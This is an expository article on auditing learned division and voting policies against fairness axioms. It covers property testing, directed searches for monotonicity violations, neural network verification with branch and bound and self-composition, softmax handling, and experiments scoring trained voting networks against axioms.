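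This makes the distance unsuitable for auditing fairness. Suppose the inputs are facts that strengthen an applicant's claim. One hidden unit adds up all the facts except the first, each with weight 1/n, and feeds the output with weight 1. Another passes the first fact to the output with weight −1. All other weights are zero. This network refuses everyone for whom the first fact holds and accepts almost everyone else. Its ordinary distance from monotone is almost 1/2, the largest possible for a yes/no function. But changing the weight of −1 to 1 turns the network into the OR function, so the original network is very close to monotone by Czumaj and Sohler's measure. The measure might help an engineer who wants to repair the network, but it doesn't reflect the harm to the applicants the network refuses.

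### Nearly satisfying the axioms

Consistency and the composition axioms are *functional equations*, which relate a function's values at different inputs and must hold for all inputs. A simpler example is f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), which defines a linear function. In 1990 Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to test this equation by checking it at random x and y, which takes three queries. For functions from strings of bits to a single bit, with addition modulo 2, if the equation fails for a share δ of pairs, then f differs from some linear function on at most a share δ of inputs.

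This approach became known as self-testing because it checks a program against its own answers, without needing a trusted copy. If the equation rarely fails, f(x + y) − f(y) gives the same value for most choices of y, and taking the most common value at each x produces an exactly linear function. Taking the most common value also corrects errors in f.

There are similar results for voting. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship always produces a consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and ranking each pair of candidates using only voters' preferences between those two. Mossel proved an approximate version in 2009. If a rule ranks pairs independently in this way and rarely produces a cycle when voters choose their rankings at random, it must be close to a dictatorship or close to violating unanimity. Keller later showed that the rule is within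 distance ε of one of these cases if the probability of a cycle is below a constant times ε³.

Approximate versions of the characterizations of division rules are hard to find, although some may exist. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) proposes measuring how often a rule satisfies an axiom, whether the axiom applies to one problem at a time or compares several. But a high frequency does not by itself show that the rule is close to one that always satisfies the axiom.

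Some approximate characterizations are easy to prove if the errors are small on every problem. Suppose that, for fixed claims, a division rule's awards from any two estates add up to within η of its award from the combined estate. If η were zero, the rule would have to be proportional, and in general every award is within 3η of the proportional one. To prove this, let S be the largest difference from the proportional award, and suppose it occurs at an estate E. If E is at most half the total claims C, doubling the estate doubles the difference to within η. The difference at 2E is then at least 2S − η, and since it cannot exceed S, S is at most η. If E is larger, the difference at C − E must be at least S − η, because everyone is paid in full at C and the difference there is zero. Doubling that estate gives a difference of at least 2S − 3η, so S is at most 3η.

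Aumann and Maschler's uniqueness theorem for the Talmud rule has an approximate version too. Suppose that in some problem with n claimants, a policy's awards to every pair are within η of the contested garment division of their combined award. Let Ann be any claimant who gets more than her Talmud award, and Bob any claimant who gets less than his. If together they get no more than they would under the Talmud rule, the contested garment rule gives Ann at most her Talmud award, so her excess is at most η. If together they get more, the same reasoning limits Bob's shortfall to η. So either every excess or every shortfall is at most η. Since total excess equals total shortfall, no award is off by more than (n − 1)η.

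That limit can be reached. Suppose 19 people claim 100 each and one claims 10,000, from an estate of 3,000. The Talmud rule gives 50 to each small claimant and 2,050 to the large one. A policy that gives the small claimants 51 each leaves 2,031 for the large one. The division within each pair is off by at most 1, but the large claimant gets 19 too little. An auditor who sets a tolerance for each pair should therefore expect larger errors in large groups.

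If a policy violates an axiom badly but only on some problems, the test result depends on how the auditor chooses the checks. Take a policy that divides proportionally among up to ten claimants and uses CEA for larger groups. It satisfies equal treatment of equals and both composition axioms exactly. Suppose the auditor tests consistency by removing one claimant at a time from groups of 3 to 20, with each size equally likely. The policy can fail only when a group shrinks from 11 to 10, which is about 6 per cent of checks. If the maximum group size increases and the switch stays halfway, this share becomes arbitrarily small, although the policy remains far from both the proportional rule and CEA. Bilateral checks reduce each group to two claimants, so they can expose the failure in any group of 11 or more, which covers 56 per cent of the sizes tested.

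Testing composition axioms also requires large changes. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, the average of the proportional rule and CEA violates composition down. If the estate falls from 200 to 199, dividing in two steps changes no award by more than 0.3 compared with dividing once. If the estate falls from 200 to 100, the largest difference is 4.2. An auditor who allowed errors of up to 1 would therefore accept the policy if the estate fell to 199 but reject it if the estate fell to 100.

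Proving approximate versions of Young's and Schlegel's theorems would probably be harder. Their proofs apply the axioms many times and use continuity, so small errors could accumulate. Until someone proves such a result, an auditor who wants to know whether a policy is close to a particular rule should compare the policy's awards directly with the rule's, which takes only one query per problem.

### The people in the remaining cases

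Suppose a policy serves 100,000 people and its distance from monotone is 1 per cent. If every case is equally likely, up to 1,000 awards would have to change to make the policy monotone. A tester that accepts the policy does not identify the people affected or show how much they lose. They could be spread evenly across the population or all have the same disability.

The average measures for smooth functions leave a similar gap. A root-mean-square error of 5 per cent of the estate could mean that every award is wrong by 5 per cent of the estate, or that one in 400 is wrong by the whole estate. Milionis and Pires warn that a mechanism can be close to an incentive-compatible one, in which nobody gains by misreporting, without any limit on what a single player can gain. Changing a single price might be enough to repair a mechanism in which someone gains a great deal by lying.

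Random sampling can miss violations concentrated in a small group of problems. If a policy violates an axiom on half the problems in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total, and nowhere else, the overall violation rate is 0.5 per cent, and 400 random checks have a 13 per cent chance of finding no violations. The auditor can instead sample each group separately. To be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below 0.75 per cent in all of 20 groups, the auditor needs about 800 checks without a violation in each group, or 16,000 in total. This covers only the groups the auditor has listed. Finding violations that affect an unexpected combination of claims usually takes a directed search.

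## Searching for violations and proving there are none

A directed search for violations needs only query access to the policy. An auditor who also has the weights can try to prove that no violations exist.

### Searching with queries alone

In property-based testing, the auditor states an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. A tool then generates inputs until some of them meet the assumption but break the assertion. For resource monotonicity, the assumption is that two problems have the same claims and the second has a larger estate. The assertion is that no award is lower in the second problem. Two problems drawn at random almost never have the same claims, so the auditor should draw one set of claims and use it for both.

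Adaptive random testing spreads the tests out by generating a pool of random candidates and keeping the one furthest from all earlier tests. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) treats each test as a pair of inputs and defines the distance between two pairs as half the difference between their lengths plus half the distance between their midpoints. If the claims stay the same, raising the estate from 100 to 110 is 142.5 away from raising it from 100 to 300, but only 10 away from raising it from 120 to 130. The tests therefore include both long and short jumps in different parts of the range.

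Unlike these two methods, Sharma and Wehrheim's own method, verification-based testing, uses the model's outputs to decide what to try next. It runs the model on random inputs and fits a decision tree to the outputs. It then uses a solver to look for a pair of inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. A solver is a program that finds values meeting a list of logical and arithmetical conditions or reports that there are none. If the model also violates monotonicity on the pair the solver finds, the search ends. If not, the method adds the model's outputs for that pair to the tree's training data, fits a new tree and searches again.

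In their loan example, the training data consist of five past decisions, in which higher incomes and longer current contracts never go with smaller loans. A tree fitted to these decisions has four rules. If the contract length is below 10, applicants with an income of at least $30,000 get a high loan and those with less get none. If it is 10 or more, applicants with an income of at least $50,000 get a high loan and those with less get a medium one. The tree reproduces all five decisions.

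To look for a violation, the method writes out the four rules twice, once for each of two applicants. It then requires that the applicants have equal incomes, that the second applicant's contract is at least as long as the first's, and that the second applicant's loan is smaller. The solver returns two applicants earning $30,000, with contract lengths of 9 and 10. The tree gives the first a high loan and the second a medium one, so a longer contract makes the applicant worse off, although nothing in the training data suggested this.

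Retraining after every failed candidate would be slow, so the method collects several candidates before retraining. It can forbid a value that the solver has already used, so that the solver returns contract lengths of 8, then 7, and so on. It can also reverse one condition on a branch of the tree, which produces candidates in other parts of the input range. In an audit of resource monotonicity, the estate would replace the contract length and an award would replace the loan.

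Sharma and Wehrheim compared the three methods on 90 models, made by training nine learning algorithms on ten data sets. One of the algorithms, LightGBM, has constraints that should guarantee monotonicity. Each method could run about 1,000 tests per model.

| Method | Violations found, all 90 models | Violations found, 10 LightGBM models |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | 42 | 0 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 | 0 |
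| Verification-based testing | 68 | 2 |

Verification-based testing was also the fastest on every model, even though it has to train trees. But it found no violation in nine models where at least one other method did. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees approximated these models poorly. Together the methods found violations in 77 of the 90 models, and it is unknown how many of the other 13 are monotone.

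### What followed the loan example

Sharma and Wehrheim describe their method as the first for automatically testing the monotonicity of models whose workings are hidden. A year later, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) extended it to any property that a user can write as an assumption and an assertion. The tool can approximate the model with a decision tree or a small neural network, and gives the solver one copy of the approximation for each input the property compares.

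Whether a search finds violations can depend on which model is used to imitate the policy, so an auditor should try both a decision tree and a neural network. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues looked for pairs of loan applicants who differed only in gender but got different answers from a classifier. They tested two classifiers whose training was supposed to prevent this. For the first, the search found no such pairs using the tree and about 20 per run using the network. For the second, it found about 121 using the tree and none using the network.

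In another experiment, the researchers trained image classifiers to name a fixed digit whenever certain pixels had certain colours, then searched for images with those pixel colours that the classifiers labelled differently. When the training data included 10,000 doctored images, these exceptions were hard to find. The search using the network imitation found one in every run, while the tree and adaptive random testing never did. Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool, stopped with an error because it could not generate images with the required pixel colours.

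For division policies, a network imitation seems a better starting point than a tree, because a tree can represent steadily rising awards only as a series of steps. When the auditor tests a candidate consistency violation on the policy, they must recompute the reduced estate from the policy's own awards, because the imitation's awards differ slightly.

Some newer tools search without an imitation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry called SobolBox, which spreads sample points evenly over the input range, then moves from the most extreme ones towards nearby maxima and minima. The same approach could help an auditor find the largest violation instead of just the first.

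### How a verifier bounds a network

A verifier reasons about whole ranges of inputs at once. The contested garment rule provides a small example. With claims of 100 and 200, the smaller claimant gets half the estate until the award reaches 50, nothing more until the estate reaches 200, and then half of every further unit. A network with two ReLU units computes this award exactly:

x(E) = E/2 − ½ReLU(E − 100) + ½ReLU(E − 200)

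Here ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that this award never exceeds the claim of 100 for any estate from 0 to 300. The crudest method tracks the range of each term separately. E/2 is at most 150, the first ReLU is at least 0, and the second is at most 100 and adds at most 50, so the award is at most 150 − 0 + 50 = 200. This bound is too loose to prove that the award stays within 100. It is a false alarm, because any estate that activates the second unit also activates the first, so no estate produces an award of 200.

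Better verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines. Its output is never below its input, and never above the line that joins its values at the two ends of the input range. In the example, the first ReLU is at least E − 100 and the second is at most E/3. The award is then at most

E/2 − (E − 100)/2 + E/6 = 50 + E/6,

which is at most 100 when the estate is at most 300. This proves the property for every estate in the range.

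If the lines leave a false alarm, the verifier splits the problem using a method called *branch and bound*. It picks a ReLU unit and treats positive and negative inputs to that unit as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. Splitting both units in the example leaves three possible cases, in which the award is E/2, 50, or E/2 − 50. With k units there can be up to 2^k cases, but the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound rules out a violation, so it rarely needs to examine them all.

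*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) changes the order in which a verifier visits the cases. Its method starts with those that seem most likely to contain a real violation, judging by how badly the bound fails and how often the verifier has already split the case. On 690 problems, it was up to 80 times as fast as earlier methods. The gain was largest for networks that violated the property, because the verifier can stop at the first violation but must settle every case to prove there are none.

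### From two runs to one network

Most division axioms compare two or more runs of a policy, but a standard verifier handles one run of one network. *Self-composition* solves this by combining copies of the network into a larger one. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) describes a general method. A small input network generates the problems to compare, each copy of the policy receives one of them, and a small output network combines the results into a single number. The auditor builds the two small networks by hand so that this number is zero or more exactly when the axiom holds for those problems. To prove the axiom, the auditor then proves that the large network never outputs a negative number.

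For resource monotonicity, the input network takes a set of claims and two numbers, s and t. It sends the smaller number to the first copy as the estate and the larger to the second. ReLU units can do this exactly, because max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t). They can also cap both estates at the sum of the claims. Both copies must receive the same claims. Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example lets the other inputs differ between the copies, which for a division policy would forbid an award from falling when the estate grows, even if the claimant's claim has shrunk.

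Boetius and Leue ran no experiments. They note that verifying this kind of property over a network's whole input range was infeasible with the tools of 2017, but that specialised methods have since succeeded.

Bounding the two copies separately gives loose bounds on the difference between them. In the contested garment example, the straight-line bounds put the award at no more than 50 + E/6 for the smaller estate E, and at no less than E′/6 for the larger estate E′. If the two estates are almost equal, these bounds allow the award to drop by nearly 50. The verifier can get much tighter bounds by tracking the difference between the copies at each unit. When the input to a ReLU rises by d, its output rises by at least 0 and at most d. If the estate rises by d, the award therefore rises by at least d/2 − d/2 + 0 = 0, which proves resource monotonicity without splitting.

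In a larger network, positive and negative weights mix, so the verifier often cannot determine which copy has the larger input at a given unit. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that considers separately the cases where the difference between the copies' inputs is positive and where it is negative. SABRE builds on RaVeN, an earlier verifier that tracks differences but does not split on their sign.

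Splitting only on these signs is not always enough. Suppose imperfect training leaves both ReLU weights in the example at 0.6 instead of ½. The difference bound then allows the award to fall by 0.1 for each unit the estate gains, or by 30 as the estate goes from 0 to 300. The network's actual awards at those estates are 0 and 90, so this is a false alarm. Because the sign of every difference is already known, the verifier has to split on the ReLU inputs themselves. This reveals a real violation, in which the award falls from 50 to 40 when the estate rises from 100 to 200. SABRE also keeps bounds for each copy, but it never splits on individual ReLU inputs, so it can fail to reach an answer however long it runs.

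Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems about *global robustness*, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to produce outputs within δ of each other. This property matters for division rules because consistency and the two composition axioms together prevent any award from changing by more than the sum of the changes in the claims and the estate. With three claimants, a policy has four inputs, so if none of them changes by more than ε, no award may change by more than 4ε. A violation of global robustness with δ = 4ε would therefore prove that the policy breaks at least one of the three axioms.

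| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

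RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN solved 115 of these, and SABRE added the other 204. Two variants that split on individual ReLU inputs instead of differences added 93 and 98 problems to RaVeN's total. The variants did better than SABRE on the small photographs, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close together.

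### Encoding the axioms

The table gives an encoding for each axiom. The claims are c, their sum is C, and the copies of the policy return awards x, y and z in that order.

| Axiom | Problems sent to the copies | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Awards within claims and summing to the estate | (c, E) | 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ, and x sums to E |
| Equal treatment of equals | (c, E) with c₁ = c₂ | x₁ = x₂ |
| Order preservation | (c, E) with c₁ ≤ c₂ | x₁ ≤ x₂ and c₁ − x₁ ≤ c₂ − x₂ |
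| Anonymity | (c, E); (c reordered, E) | y is x in the new order |
| Resource monotonicity | (c, E); (c, E′) with E ≤ E′ | xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i |
| Claims monotonicity | (c, E); (c with c₁ raised, E) | x₁ ≤ y₁ |
| Homogeneity | (c, E); (kc, kE) for a fixed k | y = kx |
| Self-duality | (c, E); (c, C − E) | x + y = c |
| Claims truncation invariance | (c, E); (c with each claim cut to at most E, E) | x = y |
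| Composition down | (c, E); (c, E′) with E′ ≤ E; (x, E′) | y = z |
| Composition up | (c, E′) with E′ ≤ E; (c − x, E − E′); (c, E) | x + y = z |
| Consistency when claimant 1 leaves | (c, E); (the other claims, the sum of the other awards) | The others get the same in y as in x |

Two proofs are enough to establish anonymity for every possible order of the claimants, even though ten claimants can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. One proof covers swapping the first two claimants, and the other covers rotating the whole list by one place. Rotating the list, swapping the first two and rotating back can swap any two neighbours, and swaps of neighbours can produce any order. Both proofs are necessary, because a policy that always takes 10 from the last-listed claimant and splits it between the others passes the swap but fails the rotation. Only the swap rules out a policy that favours whoever comes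 straight after the largest claim, counting the first place as following the last.

A similar shortcut works for homogeneity, where letting k vary would mean multiplying two unknowns. If the axiom holds exactly for k = 2 and k = 3, it also holds for every k that can be reached from 1 by repeatedly multiplying or dividing by 2 and 3. These numbers come arbitrarily close to any positive k, and ReLU networks are continuous, so the axiom holds for all positive k, provided the range of problems includes arbitrarily small ones.

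Where the table requires two amounts to be equal, the auditor should allow a small tolerance, because a computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Tolerances add up when an argument has several steps. With three claimants, any reordering takes at most two swaps or rotations, so proofs that each allow a tolerance of 0.1 guarantee anonymity only to within 0.2.

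The auditor can also prove resource monotonicity one slice of the estate's range at a time. If no award falls as the estate rises from 0 to 10, from 10 to 20, and so on, none falls over the whole range. Narrow slices are easier to verify because fewer ReLU units can switch on or off within them. Random tests often work better with large increases in the estate, but a proof needs to cover only small ones. The tolerance has to be tiny because allowing a drop of 0.1 in each of 60 slices would allow a total drop of 6.

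Consistency is harder to verify than resource monotonicity, even though both use two copies, because the awards from the first copy determine the estate in the second. Loose bounds on those awards therefore widen the range of problems that the second copy must handle. If the verifier can establish only that the departing claimant gets between 20 and 50 of an estate of 200, the second estate could be anything from 150 to 180. The composition axioms have the same difficulty, and they also turn awards into claims. An auditor should prove the first row of the table before checking these axioms, since a negative award would become a negative claim.

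### When the network outputs shares

Many networks end with a softmax, which converts a score zᵢ for each claimant into a share, e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all claimants. Multiplying the shares by the estate gives awards that always sum to the estate. This is a problem for a verifier that handles only piecewise linear functions, because the softmax contains exponentials and each award is the product of the estate and a share that also varies with the estate.

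Some axioms avoid both problems. Two claimants get equal shares exactly when their scores are equal, so the auditor can test equal treatment of equals on the scores and ignore the softmax. Anonymity, homogeneity and claims truncation invariance require the shares to stay the same. This happens exactly when the differences between scores stay the same. Claims monotonicity involves the softmax but not the product, because the estate is the same in both runs.

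Checking resource monotonicity requires multiplying a claimant's share by the estate, because the share can fall while the award does not. Under the Talmud rule in the running example, the claimant with the smallest claim gets 50 from an estate of 200 and also from an estate of 300, so the share falls from 1/4 to 1/6. A consistency check does this multiplication between the two copies of the policy, using the first copy's shares to compute the second copy's estate.

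*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to verify classifiers with a softmax. The method checks whether a network that is confident about one input puts every sufficiently similar input in the same class. For fairness, the second input differs in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The method replaces the softmax with a piecewise linear approximation and passes two copies of the network to an existing verifier.

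For n outputs, the approximation can understate the largest share by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the error from replacing a curve with straight segments, which they set at 0.005. With two outputs, only the 2δ remains. With three, the total is about 18 per cent, and with ten it is 51 per cent. In a division of 200 among three people, an error of 18 per cent is 36, more than twice the size of random arrival's consistency failure in the running example. The approximation may be good enough for deciding which class comes first, but it is too coarse for comparing awards.

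The networks tested had up to 50 neurons. It took 10 seconds to prove that gender did not affect a credit-risk network's predictions when its confidence exceeded 0.5. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, a search with a confidence threshold of 0.99 found a violation involving ethnicity in 26 seconds. Proving that there were no such violations above 0.999 took nearly three hours. That proof may have little practical use because it doesn't cover predictions with a confidence of 0.999 or less.

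The product of the estate and the share is easier to bound over small ranges. Standard linear bounds on a product are off by at most a quarter of the width of one range times the width of the other. The error is at most 1 if the estate is between 190 and 210 and the share is between 0.2 and 0.4, but it can reach 150 if the estate ranges from 0 to 600 and the share from 0 to 1. A verifier that can split the estate and the shares into small ranges can therefore get useful bounds, though it has to check many more cases. Some entrants in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe accept softmax layers and other curved functions directly.

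Another option is to change the network. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) replaces the softmax in a learned auction with *sparsemax*, which is piecewise linear, so that an exact solver can measure how much a bidder could gain by lying. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results sum to one. If the results must sum to the estate instead, the network outputs awards without having to multiply shares by the estate. When the scores are the claims, this is the constrained equal losses (CEL) rule.

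### What each result is worth as evidence

A violation is the strongest result and the easiest for others to confirm, because anyone who can query the policy can repeat the two or three evaluations involved. Under the competition's rules, if one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the tool reporting the violation must supply the inputs, and the organisers run the network on them. The auditor still has to estimate separately how often violations occur.

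A failed search is much weaker evidence. The two LightGBM models that violated monotonicity had passed both of the simpler methods, and nine other models passed verification-based testing although another method found a violation in them. A directed search also cannot bound the violation rate as random checks can, because it does not draw its tests at random from the stated distribution. Even if the solver proves that the decision tree is monotone, the policy may not be, because the tree may differ from it. SobolBox can report that a property holds after an unsuccessful search, but its developer describes this answer as "high-confidence but unsound", so an auditor should not record it as a proof.

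A timeout by itself is no evidence for or against the axiom. SABRE left 498 problems unsolved, and some of those networks may satisfy the property while others violate it. An unfinished proof can still be useful if the verifier has been splitting the range of claims and estates, because its results for the parts it has finished still hold. The auditor can report which claims and estates the proof covers and take random samples from the rest.

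A proof covers every problem in the stated range, including those nobody thought to test. It does not cover larger claims, later versions of the policy, or any software that adjusts the network's awards. It can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and some of its test problems are designed to catch faulty verifiers. A proof about exact arithmetic also may not hold for the rounded arithmetic a computer performs. At least one entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding.

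### How large a network can be verified

No single network size marks the limit of what tools can verify, because the difficulty depends heavily on how much the inputs can vary. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its problems concerned small changes to particular images, and a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool could verify it. Other problems concerned monotonicity in networks that estimate the size of database results, choose the quality of streamed video, or predict when aircraft parts will wear out. For the aircraft parts, monotonicity only had to hold near chosen data points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent contest, held in Lisbon.

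Fukuda and colleagues measured the effect of input variation. SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems when only an eighth of the inputs could differ between the two copies, but only 24 when all of them could. The average number of ReLU units that could be either on or off rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068. Their image networks, which had up to 9,518 neurons, had to satisfy the property only in a small region around a given image.

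An axiom has to hold over the whole range of claims and estates, so the collision-avoidance networks are the closest comparison. They have five inputs, one more than a policy for three claimants, and the verification problems covered their whole operating range. SABRE and RaVeN solved 109 of 230 problems on these networks, which have 305 neurons. Proving resource monotonicity therefore seems realistic, but far from certain, for a policy with a few claimants and a few hundred ReLU units. None of these studies tried to verify consistency or composition, which are probably harder.

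*SMiLE (2025)* also notes that many methods for such properties assume small ReLU networks, work for only one property, or give no guarantee. An auditor with a larger policy could train a smaller one to replace it and verify the replacement, or use an architecture that satisfies the axiom by design and so needs no verifier.

Language models are far too large for current verification tools. The 2025 competition's benchmark of vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, was limited to networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because larger ones were too hard to verify. An auditor can search for violations by a language model that divides an estate described in words, but has no practical way to prove that there are none.

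## Trained networks scored against axioms

No study published by November 2026 appears to have scored a learned division rule against the axioms for claims problems. In the closest work, on voting, researchers trained networks to turn people's rankings into a collective choice and counted how often the results violated an axiom. Others have trained networks to divide payoffs or resources, but they measured accuracy or how much people could gain by lying. Accuracy figures can still help an auditor, because a small enough error on every problem limits how badly an axiom can fail.

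### Five voting axioms

A voting rule takes a profile, which lists every voter's ranking of the alternatives, and returns one or more winners. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou trained networks on three such rules. Plurality picks the alternative that the most voters rank first. Borda gives an alternative one point for every alternative below it on each ballot and picks the one with the most points. Copeland picks the alternative that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. Suppose three voters rank *a* above *b* above *c*, and two rank *b* above *c* above *a*. Plurality and Copeland pick *a*, while Borda picks *b* by 7 points to 6.

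*Anonymity* requires that reordering the voters leave the winners unchanged. *Neutrality* requires that renaming the alternatives rename the winners in the same way. The *Condorcet principle* requires that an alternative be the only winner if it beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Borda violates this in the example, where three of the five voters prefer a to both b and c, but a is not the only winner. The *Pareto principle* requires that an alternative lose if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. In the example, c must lose because all five voters prefer b to c.

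*Independence* requires that, for any winner and any loser, the loser still loses after voters change their rankings, as long as no voter changes the order of those two. Borda fails this as well. If the two voters who rank b first move a above c, then a gets 8 points and wins, although no voter has changed the order of a and b.

For a division rule, anonymity requires that relabelling the inputs relabels the outputs in the same way, as neutrality does in voting. Anonymity in voting instead requires the output to stay the same when the voters are relabelled.

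The study's *satisfaction degree* is the share of sampled profiles that satisfy an axiom, among those to which it applies. The violation rate is 100 per cent minus this share. Hornischer and Terzopoulou sampled 400 profiles for each axiom. To test anonymity or neutrality on one profile, they ran the network on 50 random relabellings and counted a violation if any of them changed the result. For independence, they tried 256 altered profiles for every pair of a winner and a loser.

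### High accuracy, low neutrality

The experiments used three kinds of trained network: a multi-layer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers; a convolutional network, which processes the profile as if it were an image; and a word-embedding classifier. The word-embedding classifier treats each ranking as a word, converts the words to vectors and classifies the average of the vectors. The average does not depend on the order of the rankings, so this network is anonymous whatever its weights.

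Each kind of network learned each rule from four kinds of profile, with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. The simplest profiles contain uniformly random rankings. In Mallows profiles, the rankings cluster around a reference ranking. In urn profiles, voters tend to repeat rankings that others have chosen. In Euclidean profiles, voters and alternatives are points on a plane, and voters prefer closer alternatives. Training took 15,000 steps of 200 profiles each.

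With uniformly random rankings, the word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality chose exactly the right winners on 95.4 per cent of test profiles, but its neutrality score was 19.5 points below the rule's 100 per cent. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found large neutrality losses for every rule, architecture and distribution they tested. The perceptron and the convolutional network, whose designs do not guarantee anonymity, also had large anonymity losses.

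Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew their training and test profiles from the same distribution, so this gap does not depend on unfamiliar data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, instead describe it as appearing when the test profiles differ from the training profiles.

The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test. A network scores on accuracy by being right about one profile, but scores on neutrality only if its answers also match on 50 renamed copies. One can therefore see the results as surprisingly good or surprisingly bad.

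If each check used a single renaming instead of 50 attempts, the same network would have a violation rate of at most 9.2 per cent. When rankings are uniformly random, a renamed profile is as likely as the original, so the network gets each wrong 4.6 per cent of the time. Plurality is neutral, so one renaming can reveal a violation only if the network is wrong about at least one of the two profiles. An auditor who reports a violation rate should therefore say how many renamings each check used.

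The errors also seem to cluster. If they occurred independently across profiles, only about 9 per cent of profiles with seven alternatives would pass all 50 comparisons. Across profiles with one to seven alternatives, about half would fail, but only 19.5 per cent did. The network probably makes most of its mistakes on close elections and their renamed copies. About a seventh of the profiles had only one alternative, so renaming could not have revealed a violation.

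Every network satisfied the Pareto principle perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most profiles to which the axiom applies have only a few voters. With uniformly random rankings, ten voters all prefer one given alternative to another in only one profile out of 1,024.

Some networks satisfied the Condorcet principle more often than the rule they were copying. In one case, the rule satisfied it on 73.25 per cent of applicable profiles and the network on 79.75 per cent. Errors in copying a rule can therefore make a network satisfy an axiom more often when the rule itself violates that axiom.

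### Learning from relabelled examples

One possible remedy is to teach the network that labels do not matter. Hornischer and Terzopoulou took profiles with known winners, renamed the alternatives or reordered the voters, and trained networks on the resulting copies. In one version, they trained a network on ordinary profiles and duplicated it, then continued training one on the copies and the other on the same number of fresh profiles. In another, every batch mixed fresh profiles and copies in a fixed proportion.

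Neither version reliably improved neutrality or anonymity compared with fresh profiles. The convolutional network and the word-embedding classifier almost always scored lower on neutrality after further training on renamed copies. In the mixed batches, the proportion of copies often made little difference, and where it mattered, neutrality was nearly always highest with no copies. The copies did reduce the need for fresh profiles, since the perceptron and the word-embedding classifier were about as accurate with 10 per cent fresh profiles and 90 per cent copies as with fresh profiles alone.

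This comparison favors fresh profiles over renamed copies, because a computer can generate any number of fresh profiles and label them with the known rule. When rankings are uniformly random, a renamed copy is also a random profile, but it repeats a pattern the network has already seen. Someone training a division policy on a few hundred real bankruptcies cannot generate fresh cases, so reordering the claimants may be the best way to get more data. That would probably make the policy more accurate, but these results give no reason to expect it to become anonymous.

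### Training on the axioms themselves

In their last experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained the networks to satisfy axioms rather than to copy a rule. They penalized all three networks for violating the Condorcet and Pareto principles and for choosing no winner, since a network that never chose anyone could satisfy the axioms trivially. They also penalized two of the networks, but not the word-embedding classifier, for violating independence and anonymity, which requires that reordering the voters not change the output.

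A trained network was made neutral by running it on every possible renaming of the alternatives, reversing the renaming in each output and averaging the results. With at most five alternatives, this takes up to 120 runs. The table gives satisfaction degrees in per cent for uniformly random rankings. The average also covers the Pareto principle, on which every rule and network scored 100. Stable Voting, a recent rule that uses the margins of head-to-head votes, had the highest average of the 16 known rules compared.

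| Rule or network | Average | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 88.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Borda | 86.5 | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 85.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Plurality | 81.8 | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 |
| Word-embedding classifier, averaged over renamings | 87.6 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 |
| Word-embedding classifier | 81.7 | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
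| Perceptron, averaged over renamings | 85.3 | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 42.2 |
| Perceptron | 77.1 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 |

The best network averaged 87.6, one point below Stable Voting. With 400 profiles per axiom, chance could easily produce a gap this size. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five runs of the test, the order reversed, with 88.5 for the network and 88.1 for Stable Voting.

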